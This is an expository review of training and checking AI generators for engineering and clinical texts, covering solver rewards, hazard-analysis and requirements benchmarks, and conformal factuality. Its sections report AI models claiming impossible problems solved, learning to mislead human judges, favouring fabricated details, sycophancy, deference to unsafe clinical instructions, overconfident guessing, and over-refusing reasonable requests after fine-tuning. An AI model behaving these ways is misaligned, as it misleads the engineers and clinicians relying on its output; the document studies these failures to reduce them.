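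Models seem to be getting better at rejecting impossible engineering problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) compares older and newer models on five kinds of design, including a two-span beam and a turbine disk. Of 24 flawed problems that both models answered, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 19 that its predecessor, Sonnet 5, accepted, and Sonnet 5 rejected none that Sonnet 5.5 accepted. The failure in the title is serious in text that engineers work from, because the reader sees a finished calculation but no mention of the flaw the model noticed. A developer who trains a model only on solvable problems and rewards correct numbers never rewards it for reporting that a problem has no solution.

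### When the reward rises and the skill does not

In *BeamPERL*, Hage and Buehler (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on beam problems without showing it worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer matched that of a symbolic solver, which works with formulas. The best version raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 66.7% over the original model.

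The improvement carried over to beams with more loads than those in training, but not to beams whose supports had moved. In all of these beams, the upward forces equal the downward forces and the turning effects cancel out, so a model that had learned to apply these two rules should have handled both changes. Hage and Buehler conclude that their model had learned solution templates instead. They also found that versions from the middle of training reasoned best. With further training, the reward stayed high but the model got worse at unfamiliar beams, so a developer who tracked only the reward would have kept a weaker version.

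In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that this study had only 24 test problems and no comparison with SFT or any other control. It shows that reward and robustness can diverge, but not that the pass-or-fail reward caused the divergence. Their own study, which is larger and better controlled, concerns steel frames under a sideways load, such as wind. A storey's drift is the sideways movement of its upper floor relative to the floor below, divided by the storey's height. The model reads a description of the frame and has to find the storey with the largest drift, because that storey governs the design.

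Li and colleagues used the solver OpenSees to compute the drifts of about 4,000 frames with three or four storeys. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B by SFT on identical descriptions, varying only what the answer contained. One copy learned to rank all the storeys, another to give the largest drift as a number, and another to state whether the frame passed a drift limit. They tested the copies on 150 taller frames with five or six storeys, where random guessing finds the governing storey 18% of the time.

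| Answer used in training | Governing storey found | Found when the prompt included two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all storeys | 86% | 74% |
| Name of the governing storey | 85% | 75% |
| Largest drift | 56% | 50% |
| Pass or fail | 15% | 32% |
| Ranking in shuffled order | 24% | 37% |
| No training | 25% | 30% |

The second column of results is the fairer comparison for the copies that were never trained to produce a ranking, since the examples show them the format. Even with the examples, the copy trained on pass or fail did about as well as the untrained model. It predicted compliance better than always guessing the most common verdict would, but it had not learned where a frame is weak. In one test frame, the third storey had the lightest columns but also a brace, and the fifth was the only storey without one. The copy trained on rankings correctly put the fifth storey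 first. The copy trained on the largest drift and the untrained model both chose the third, apparently because its columns were the lightest.

An engineer who wants to strengthen a frame needs to know which storey to work on. A pass-or-fail label is easy to compute for any frame, but in this experiment the model learned almost nothing from it about which storey to strengthen.

The team then continued training from the ranking copy, on frames with fewer regularities for the model to exploit. During GRPO, the solver scored the model's own rankings, and the average reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93. Accuracy on new frames went from 66.0% to 68.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (*P* = .42). SFT on the solver's correct rankings raised accuracy to 74.7%.

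Most of this gap came from the training settings, so it is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The two runs differed in the number of training steps and in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters. When Li and colleagues matched both, using a learning rate ten times higher than in the original GRPO run, each method reached 76.0%. When they raised the rate another tenfold, SFT scored 68.7% and GRPO 48.7%. The matched results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The flat accuracy in the original GRPO run is better established and is a good reason to report accuracy on new problems alongside the reward.

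Training on the domain helped a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 found the governing storey in about half of the harder frames, close to the result of a simple 30-line formula. It did no better than the formula even with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and the much smaller trained model beat Claude by 30 percentage points. Neither model could use a solver, and Li and colleagues expect that a model with one would solve the task. They warn against using their models for real design because the frames are synthetic and the physics is simplified.

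A program can also score the steps of a calculation, not only its result. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) does this for trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Its software records each operation of a truss solver as a numbered step. It can then replace one operation with a plausible student error, such as a moment with the wrong sign, and recalculate every later force that depends on that step. The record therefore identifies the first wrong step exactly. *TrussTutor-Bench* uses these records to test whether models can find mistakes. A developer could use similar records to reward sound steps, but only where a generator's steps correspond to those of a solver.

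### Rewards from simulated physics

Many engineering results vary in accuracy rather than being simply right or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or the speed of a fluid vary across space and time. Such a program can run without raising an error and still simulate heat spreading far too quickly.

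The models first learned from a collection of working programs by SFT. In the GRPO stage that followed, software ran each generated program on problems that the model had not seen and computed the reward

$$R = V \cdot e^{-E/T_1} \cdot e^{-D/T_2}$$

$V$ is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right arrangement, and 0 otherwise. $E$ is the relative error compared with a trusted solution. $D$ compares how closely the result and the trusted solution satisfy the original equation, since the trusted solution is also an approximation. It is zero when both satisfy the equation equally closely. The constants $T_1$ and $T_2$ set how quickly the reward falls. With $T_1 = 0.1$, for example, an error of 5% multiplies the reward by 0.61 and an error of 20% multiplies it by 0.14.

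Multiplying the factors prevents a program from making up for a bad solution with good formatting. The reward in the infertility study allowed that kind of compensation because it added up points for separate fields.

The full reward beat a reward based on $V$ alone by 8 to 13 percentage points and reduced the error by 38%. The simpler reward did not measure accuracy, so this comparison shows that rewarding accuracy helps, but not that a graded score is better than a pass-or-fail test of accuracy. The trained models also improved on some kinds of equations not included in training. The request always stated the equation, so an engineer who chooses one that ignores turbulence will get an accurate solution to that equation even if turbulence matters.

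Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, applied simulation rewards to whole machines in Besiege, a computer game in which players build vehicles and catapults from standard parts. A language model lists the parts and how they attach, the game simulates the machine, and the reward depends on, for instance, how far the machine throws a boulder. Machines that cannot be assembled score zero. After reinforcement learning, the best machine Qwen2.5-14B produced was better than its best from the same number of attempts before training.

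Improving the best machine a model produces helps a designer who can simulate every attempt and keep the best one, but average performance is a better guide for someone who takes the first draft. Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes described a sensible mechanism and then wrote a list of parts that did not build it. A reward computed from the machine's performance does not score the description. An engineering report usually contains both a description and an input file, and the person who approves it may read the description more closely.

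A simulation only approximates the world, and training needs one that takes little compute. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) measures how much this can worsen the design of genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Regret is the gap between the best available design and the design that the low-compute simulator ranks first, when both are scored by a more trusted simulator. If the top-ranked design scores 70 and the best design scores 90, the regret is 20. Automatic optimisers found designs with high regret. Rescoring a limited number of candidates with the trusted simulator may help, though the benefit of such remedies varied with the compute they required and the available parts.

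### A solver that accepts or rejects buildings

A solver can also control which designs a system outputs, without training the language model. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a building, such as adding a wall or a stiff core around the lifts, but only a physics program can accept the design. After the model proposes a change, ordinary software searches for the smallest columns that work.

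For each requirement, the physics program computes a margin, which is how far the design is within the limit, as a fraction of that limit. If a building code allows 100 millimetres of sideways movement and the program predicts 90, the margin is 0.10. If it predicts 120, the margin is −0.20. The program accepts a design only if no margin is negative, so very strong columns cannot make up for too much sideways movement.

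When Jiang and colleagues let a language model accept or reject the designs and changed nothing else, 58.4% of the accepted designs failed to comply. This is strong evidence against using a language model as the judge where a solver is available. They also tested their system's designs with checks not used in the search, including simulations with recorded earthquakes. The table gives the share of answers that passed for each of four language models.

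| Language model | Checks used in the search | New earthquake check | New wind check | Beam proportions | All new checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |

Many failures in the column on beam proportions occurred because the search in these runs left out the rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. A developer can easily add that rule. The earthquake failures are harder to fix, because the search had already applied the loads that building codes prescribe, and many designs that passed under those loads failed under loads from recorded earthquakes. The new simulations were themselves simplified, since they applied shaking in one direction and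 did not model permanent damage.

The system can start from a sketch or photographs, which the language model has to interpret. In the tests, however, the physics program always used the building's true shape. Jiang and colleagues did this to measure design errors separately from perception errors, which is reasonable for an experiment. In practice, the program would not have the true shape, so if the language model misread the sketch or photographs, the program could accept a sound design for a building the client did not ask for.

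### Hazard analyses

No solver can decide which hazards belong in a hazard analysis, but a program can enforce much of the analysis's form. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) automate Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which checks for four standard ways a command can become dangerous, such as a brake command never coming or coming too late. Their software creates a slot for each way each command could go wrong, so five commands produce 20 slots. The language model has to fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies.

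This prevents the model from skipping a combination. But the model also writes the list of commands, and a command missing from that list gets no slots. Other checks flag vague wording, unverified standards and missing statements of confidence. If a check finds an error, the software withholds the PDF until someone fixes it or an engineer records a reason for overriding the check. A safety constraint that is precise and properly linked to a hazard can pass all of these checks and still be too weak to prevent the accident.

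In an automotive hazard analysis, the ISO 26262 table effectively sets the risk level by adding three ratings: severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly avoid the accident). A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM (ordinary quality management). A hazard with severity, exposure and controllability all at 3 is a C. If a model wrongly rates its controllability as 1, the level falls to A, and a program that checks the sum won't detect the error.

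Wu and colleagues built their SAFARI benchmark from 3,000 industrial cases, all involving a car that delivers unintended drive force. The cases differ in driving situation, including the road, weather, speed and other traffic. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and texts. A senior engineer settled the rest. The two reviewers were checking existing analyses, so engineers writing their own might agree less often.

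The nine models' best score for the risk level, 0.261, is a macro-F1. To compute it, one first takes each level separately. Precision is the share of the model's C ratings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true Cs that it finds. The F1 score for level C combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these F1 scores across all levels. Suppose 80 of 100 hazards are QM and the rest are A, B or C. A model that always answers QM is right in 80% of cases. Its F1 is 0.89 for QM and 0 for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22. A low macro-F1 can therefore reveal that a model with high accuracy misses the serious hazards. In SAFARI, the most accurate model chose the right level in 53.3% of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.247. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher macro-F1,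 although it was right in only 41.5% of cases.

The models did best at rating severity, with a top macro-F1 of 0.514, and worst at rating controllability, with 0.216. Severity depends largely on speeds and on who might be hit, which the case descriptions include. Controllability also depends on how a surprised driver would react.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made their ratings more dangerous. Of the hazards that engineers had rated A, B or C, the nine models together rated 14.9% as QM without written reasoning and 41.0% with it, an error that would remove the hazard from the special safety process. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Written reasoning did improve the models' estimates of how quickly the car must respond to a fault, so its effect depends on the task.

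A developer could try training on this kind of text with a language model as the judge, as clinical teams do with rubrics. In SAFARI, the judge's scores for the written parts of 180 sampled outputs had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified engineers, where 1 is perfect. But the judge was given the engineers' own answer each time. Scoring new hazards would require either new expert answers or a judge that works without them and may be much less reliable. Close agreement on a sample also does not show that the judge would remain reliable once training began to exploit its mistakes.

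### Requirements

Engineers define the problem through requirements, which state what a system must do. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that correcting a requirement costs about eight times as much during design as when engineers first write it, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation.

In one study, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic looked for faults in two sets of requirements, one for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Experts had already judged the requirements against the quality criteria of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. Over a hundred runs, the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the faults the experts had identified and falsely flagged 11% of what they considered sound.

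Even with a false-alarm rate of 11%, most of the model's warnings can be wrong when faults are rare. Suppose experts make 200 judgements about a set of requirements and find 20 faults. At these rates, the model would find about nine faults, miss eleven and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly two of every three warnings would waste the engineer's time.

Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Changing the temperature made only a modest difference, which suggests that random sampling did not cause most of the misses. SAFARI and this benchmark both tested general models, so they show how difficult the tasks are but not what training on hazard analyses or requirements could achieve. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,600 of their cases for training, but used them only as a source of prompt examples.

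The models in the requirements study almost always failed to detect unnecessary or incorrect requirements. A requirement is unnecessary if the system would meet every need without it, and incorrect if it misstates the need. Neither fault is always visible in the wording. For example, "The beam shall carry a uniform load of 10 kN/m over a span of 6 m" is clear and easy to verify, and only someone who knows that the beams are three metres apart can tell that it is wrong.

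## Why alignment does not imply correctness

Developers train generators on expert judgement partly because they expect the resulting texts to be correct. The inference from "trained to match expert judgement" to "correct" depends on five premises:

1. Experts prefer correct texts to incorrect ones.
2. They notice the errors in the texts they judge.
3. The training signal records their judgement.
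4. What the model learns in training carries over to new cases.
5. The model has the knowledge that each case requires.

Each premise is true much of the time, and training on expert judgement often makes a model more accurate. But all five premises must hold for a particular text before we can conclude from the training that it is correct. If one fails, the text may still be correct, but the training is not enough to show it.

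### What experts like besides correctness

In practice, experts choosing between two texts are not told which is correct, though nearly all would choose it if they knew. The texts also differ in length, tone and confidence. In the infertility study, specialists rated plans with the charted dose almost the same as plans with a different dose, so their ratings must have depended mostly on other qualities.

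People tend to like agreement. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites a study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task, and concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that one reason is that an answer seems more helpful if it assumes the user is right.

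People also like warmth, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for it affects accuracy. They rewrote answers from real conversations with language models in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o. The warm models' error rate on medical exam questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models'. Across four sets of questions, the average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11 when the user had stated a wrong belief. The researchers also trained three of the models on curt, neutral versions of the same answers. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by up to 13, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, probably caused the loss of accuracy.

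This experiment shows that training for a pleasant quality can make a model less accurate. It does not show that experts favour warm texts, because it used rewritten answers rather than anyone's preferences. Having experts mark correctness separately from tone, or ignore tone, should help, but only where they can tell which text is correct.

### Errors that judges miss

Suppose a model writes two drafts of a clinic note. One reports only what happened during the visit, and the other adds an examination finding that the model made up. A judge notices the fabrication with probability $q$ and then rejects that draft. Otherwise the judge prefers the fuller, fabricated draft 80% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The fabricated draft therefore wins with probability

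$$P = 0.8\,(1-q)$$

If the judge notices 30% of fabrications, the fabricated draft wins 56% of comparisons, so training favours it. Training disfavours the fabricated draft only when $q$, the share of fabrications the judge notices, is above 0.375, because the draft then loses more often than it wins.

The formulas for reward models and reinforcement learning in the section on clinical training show how large the effect can be. The last column of the table assumes that the model can write only these two drafts, that it wrote them equally often before training, that the reward model learns the judge's choices exactly, and that $\beta$ is 0.3.

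| Chance that the judge notices | Fabricated draft wins | Fabricated drafts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 69% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.03% |

Training can help even when judges miss some fabrications. Even if judges always chose the fuller draft when they noticed nothing wrong, training would discourage fabrication as long as they noticed more than half of the fabrications. But a model trained on the choices of a judge who notices half of them still fabricates in one draft out of five.

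The average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose half of the fabrications are obvious and half are subtle, and the judge notices 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The judge notices 50% overall, well above the threshold. But the obvious fabrications win 8% of their comparisons and the subtle ones win 72%. Training therefore nearly eliminates the obvious fabrications and makes the subtle ones more common, so most of the remaining errors are hard for people to see.

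Real detection rates can be this low. Alibaba's automatic judge of medical assertions detected about a third of the false ones, which would put it just below the threshold in this example.

In the classic experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models were small and are now very old.

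*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so training does not have to produce ever more convincing falsehoods. But the warmth experiment shows that some training still makes models less accurate in ways that standard tests can miss. Neither of these later papers repeated Wen and colleagues' measurement of how many wrong answers people accept.

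Developers can also raise the detection rate. A judge with the transcript of the visit can check every finding in the note against it, and a solver will catch nearly every arithmetic error in a beam calculation. This is probably the best reply to the example, though checking a long note line by line takes an expert far longer than choosing the better of two drafts.

### Scores that reward guessing

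A training signal can also fail to capture a judgement that the experts made correctly. Most doctors would rather read "dose not recorded" than a wrong dose, but a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives both of these 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scores are a main reason why models still make things up. A guess may earn a point and declining to answer never does, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well on average as one that declines when unsure. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

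Although these tests are not training signals, Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores shape models because developers use them to choose their data, methods and models. This is plausible, but their experiments examine the scores and not developers' decisions.

In one of these experiments, four leading models from 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then added a simple check, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered rightly or wrongly. (The figures for wrong answers follow from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.)

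| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. Each model still scores lower on accuracy with the check, because accuracy counts only right answers. Similarly, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on this test, although it answers more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly and GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors.

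Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer should be $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

Developers can repair this fault in the signal by using the same idea in training, as Reflection AI did when it gave its model half a point for declining. It is less clear how well this works for long documents, where a model has to decide whether to include each statement, not only whether to answer. Stated penalties are also limited in practice, since users rarely tell a model how sure it should be.

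### Calibration after training

The same experiment tested whether the models could tell when to decline. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so each would have done better by declining every question. They answered too many questions they had a poor chance of getting right.

Preference training may be part of the cause. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities, because its loss grows when the model gives too much or too little probability to a token. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward that may not depend on calibration. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such rewards favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

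The evidence that directly compares a model before and after reinforcement learning dates from 2023. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which used the probabilities that the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. These probabilities matched the model's accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The newer test covers only finished models, so it shows that they were overconfident but not which stage of training made them so.

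In a generated hazard analysis, a confident statement that a driver can easily avoid the accident is weak evidence that the driver can if the model would have stated a guess just as confidently.

### Sycophancy and other failures on new cases

Training can cover only some of the cases in which a generative model will be used. In structural mechanics, a model that had received high rewards failed when a beam's supports were moved. In medicine, the wording of a request can be enough to make a model fail.

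*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests that rest on a false assumption, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. Using 50 pairs of brand and generic names, the team asked each model to write text that treated the two names as different drugs. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so missing knowledge does not explain the results.

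GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 70B refused 21. When the prompt permitted refusal and included a reminder to recall the relevant facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the correct reason. The reminder helps a user who suspects a problem, but a patient who doesn't know that the two drugs are the same has no reason to add it.

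The same study also contains good evidence that trained behaviour can extend to topics outside the training data. After fine-tuning on 300 false-assumption requests with clear refusals, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, compared with 12 before, and gave the correct reason in 79. Refusals also increased for false requests about singers, writers and places. However, the training also reduced compliance with reasonable requests. GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with 12.

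All of those models are now old. A larger study, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models in about 10 million runs of clinical decisions. Some scenarios were invented, and others came from 100 real discharge recommendations. In one scenario based on a real recommendation, the chart says to repeat blood tests within a week, but someone asks the model not to arrange them, to reduce the workload. The model chooses among four actions, two of which are unsafe.

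| Scenarios | Unsafe choices | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The reminder told the model to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety. Without it, models made unsafe choices in 14.3% of runs when the request was neutral and in 16.0% when it came as an order from a superior. Omar and colleagues emphasise that models defer to authority, but the effect was small, so most of the unsafe choices came from following an ordinary instruction. The study did not give the same cases to clinicians, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

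Authority had more influence in EchoBench, where a user presses a model to accept a wrong reading of a medical image. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of such trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Specialised medical models such as LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, though some of them were failing to follow instructions at all rather than giving in to the user. Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that medical training makes a model more likely to keep a correct medical answer.

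Pressure can make a model hedge rather than change its answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, varying who was asking and how anxious they sounded. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases instead of switching to a different treatment. The effects differed between models, and no way of asking consistently brought a model closer to the specialists' consensus.

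The newest models may resist false assumptions better. In the test described in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rejected all six impossible beams, though nobody pressed them to accept any.

A model can also change after its developer has finished training it. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how quantization, or a little random noise in the parameters, can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It also reports that a short additional stage of training, which tests the model with slightly altered parameters, makes the model more robust. The paper concerns refusals, not factual accuracy, but it is a good reason for a hospital that quantizes a model to repeat the developer's tests on the quantized version.

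### Knowledge the model does not have

Even a model that experts have trained perfectly cannot report a fact it has no access to. For pre-trained models, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many others never appear. The result holds even if the training data contain no errors, but it assumes that the model is calibrated, as pre-trained models tend to be.

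Clinical and engineering texts are full of facts that a model could not learn from any training data, such as a patient stopping her blood thinner last week or a contractor moving a column yesterday. The model has to get them from the recording, the patient's record or the drawings.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* shows that models differ widely in how often they decline. The study tested 57 models on 200 invented microbial species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5-nano described an invented species as if it were real in 0.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 2.5% and Llama 3.2 3B in 92%. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so declining does not seem to require the most knowledge. But a model that answered "NA" to everything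 would have scored perfectly on these questions.

Declining to fill a gap also has limits when people have to work from the text. If the dose is missing from the record, "dose not recorded" is much better than an invented dose, but the next prescriber still has to find the actual dose. Retrieval can supply a missing guideline or laboratory result if somebody has stored it and the software finds the right one.

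### The alignment tax

Training can also remove abilities that the model already had, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured it by training two models to refuse harmful requests, using several methods. Before and after this training, they tested the models' mathematics with GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

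| Safety training | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 51.7% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| W-DOOR | 71.1% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| DPO on safety labels | 62.6% | 80.7% | 74.3% |
| BFPO | 78.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| NSPO (the team's own) | 76.4% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

The alignment tax depends heavily on the method and the model. SafeRLHF lowered Llama 3's score on word problems by almost 24 percentage points, while BFPO slightly raised the scores of both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. DPO substantially reduced Llama 3's performance but barely reduced Qwen2.5's. These are small models from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that alignment does not always impose a tax.

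Niu and colleagues avoid most of the loss by restricting which changes training can make. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs, $K$, by a matrix of parameters, $W$. The method collects inputs from ordinary tasks and then allows only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

so the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. In practice the method is approximate, and it protects only what the sample of inputs represents. The team used 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. A developer of a clinical generator would have to add clinical examples to have much reason to expect the same protection for knowledge about drugs.

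A model can score well on general tests after alignment training and still have become less accurate elsewhere. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, four of the five models trained for warmth kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, but warmth training still raised errors on medical questions. To find out whether alignment training has damaged a generator, a buyer therefore needs to compare the model before and after that training on the kinds of text it will write.

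### Lower error rates and single texts

The best argument for inferring correctness from alignment is that developers can reward accuracy directly, using a solver, a known answer or a check of single assertions, instead of relying on what experts like or notice. Preference training can also improve accuracy. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human or automated feedback reduced hallucinations. Alignment training does not generally make models less accurate.

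A direct reward removes much of the doubt about experts' taste and attention, but only for the statements that the program checks. The model still needs the facts and has to apply what it learned to new cases. The developer can usually show only a lower error rate on a set of test texts.

That is a good reason to choose one generator over another. But an error rate describes a population of texts, and the person who signs a note has one text in front of them. Suppose a hospital tests a generator on 1,000 notes before and after further training, with these invented results:

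| | 900 routine notes | 100 complex notes | All 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error before | 36 (4%) | 4 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Notes with a serious error after | 9 (1%) | 11 (11%) | 20 (2%) |

The training has halved the overall error rate to 2%, and the hospital's patients are better off on average if the errors are equally harmful. But the error rate on complex notes is now 11%, nearly three times what it was before. The overall rate would mislead a doctor with a complex note, and it would mislead a clinic that treats mostly complex patients even more.

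Real averages mix cases in the same way. The overall rate of unsafe choices in Omar and colleagues' study was 11.7%, which combines 8.1% for invented scenarios with 30.0% for those based on real discharge records. The overall rate is closer to the first because most runs used invented scenarios.

Dividing the notes into narrower groups gives the doctor a more relevant error rate, but that rate, like calibrated confidence, doesn't identify which notes are wrong. She can learn more about an individual note by checking whether its medicine list matches the patient's record.

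## What can be guaranteed about a generated text

An error rate on test notes describes only those notes. To promise something about a new note, a developer needs a guarantee, which consists of a property, the cases it covers, the probability that the property holds in those cases, and the assumptions behind that probability.

For example, a program can check that every medicine in a discharge letter also appears in the patient's record. If the program reads both lists correctly, this property holds with 100% probability for all letters that pass the check. The guarantee is strong but narrow, because the letter may still leave out a medicine and the record may be wrong.

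An incomplete claim is hard to use. If a maker advertises a note generator as "99% accurate", the figure could refer to single statements or to whole notes. If it refers to statements, and each note contains twenty of them with errors occurring independently, about 18% of notes contain at least one error.

### Deleting doubtful statements

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses cases people have already checked to turn a program's confidence scores, however poor, into a known error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to long texts. Its method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims from a draft until the remaining claims are probably all correct.

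Suppose a hospital uses this method for chest X-ray reports. A language model splits each draft into single claims, and software gives each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's most promising score came from having the model write five more answers to the same request and counting how many of them supported the claim. Radiologists then check every claim in 99 drafts. One draft might look like this, with invented scores:

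| Claim | Score | Supported by the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is of normal size | 0.95 | Yes |
| There is no fracture | 0.90 | Yes |
| There is fluid around the left lung | 0.70 | No |
| Neither lung has collapsed | 0.60 | Yes |

For each checked draft, software finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the software keeps only claims that score above the threshold, the threshold for this draft is 0.70, which also removes the true claim about collapsed lungs. A draft with no false claims has a threshold of 0.

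The hospital accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10% and has $n = 99$ checked drafts. It sorts the 99 thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest threshold is 0.82. In every new draft, the software deletes all claims that score 0.82 or less, and the language model joins the rest into a report. (The model must not add or change any claims at this step.)

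The new draft also has a threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has checked the draft's claims. If the draft comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the threshold is no higher than 0.82, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance that every retained claim is supported is therefore at least 90%.

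This argument requires the 100 drafts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It needs no assumption about the language model or the quality of its scores. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete most true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 requests from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but deleted roughly half of the claims. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

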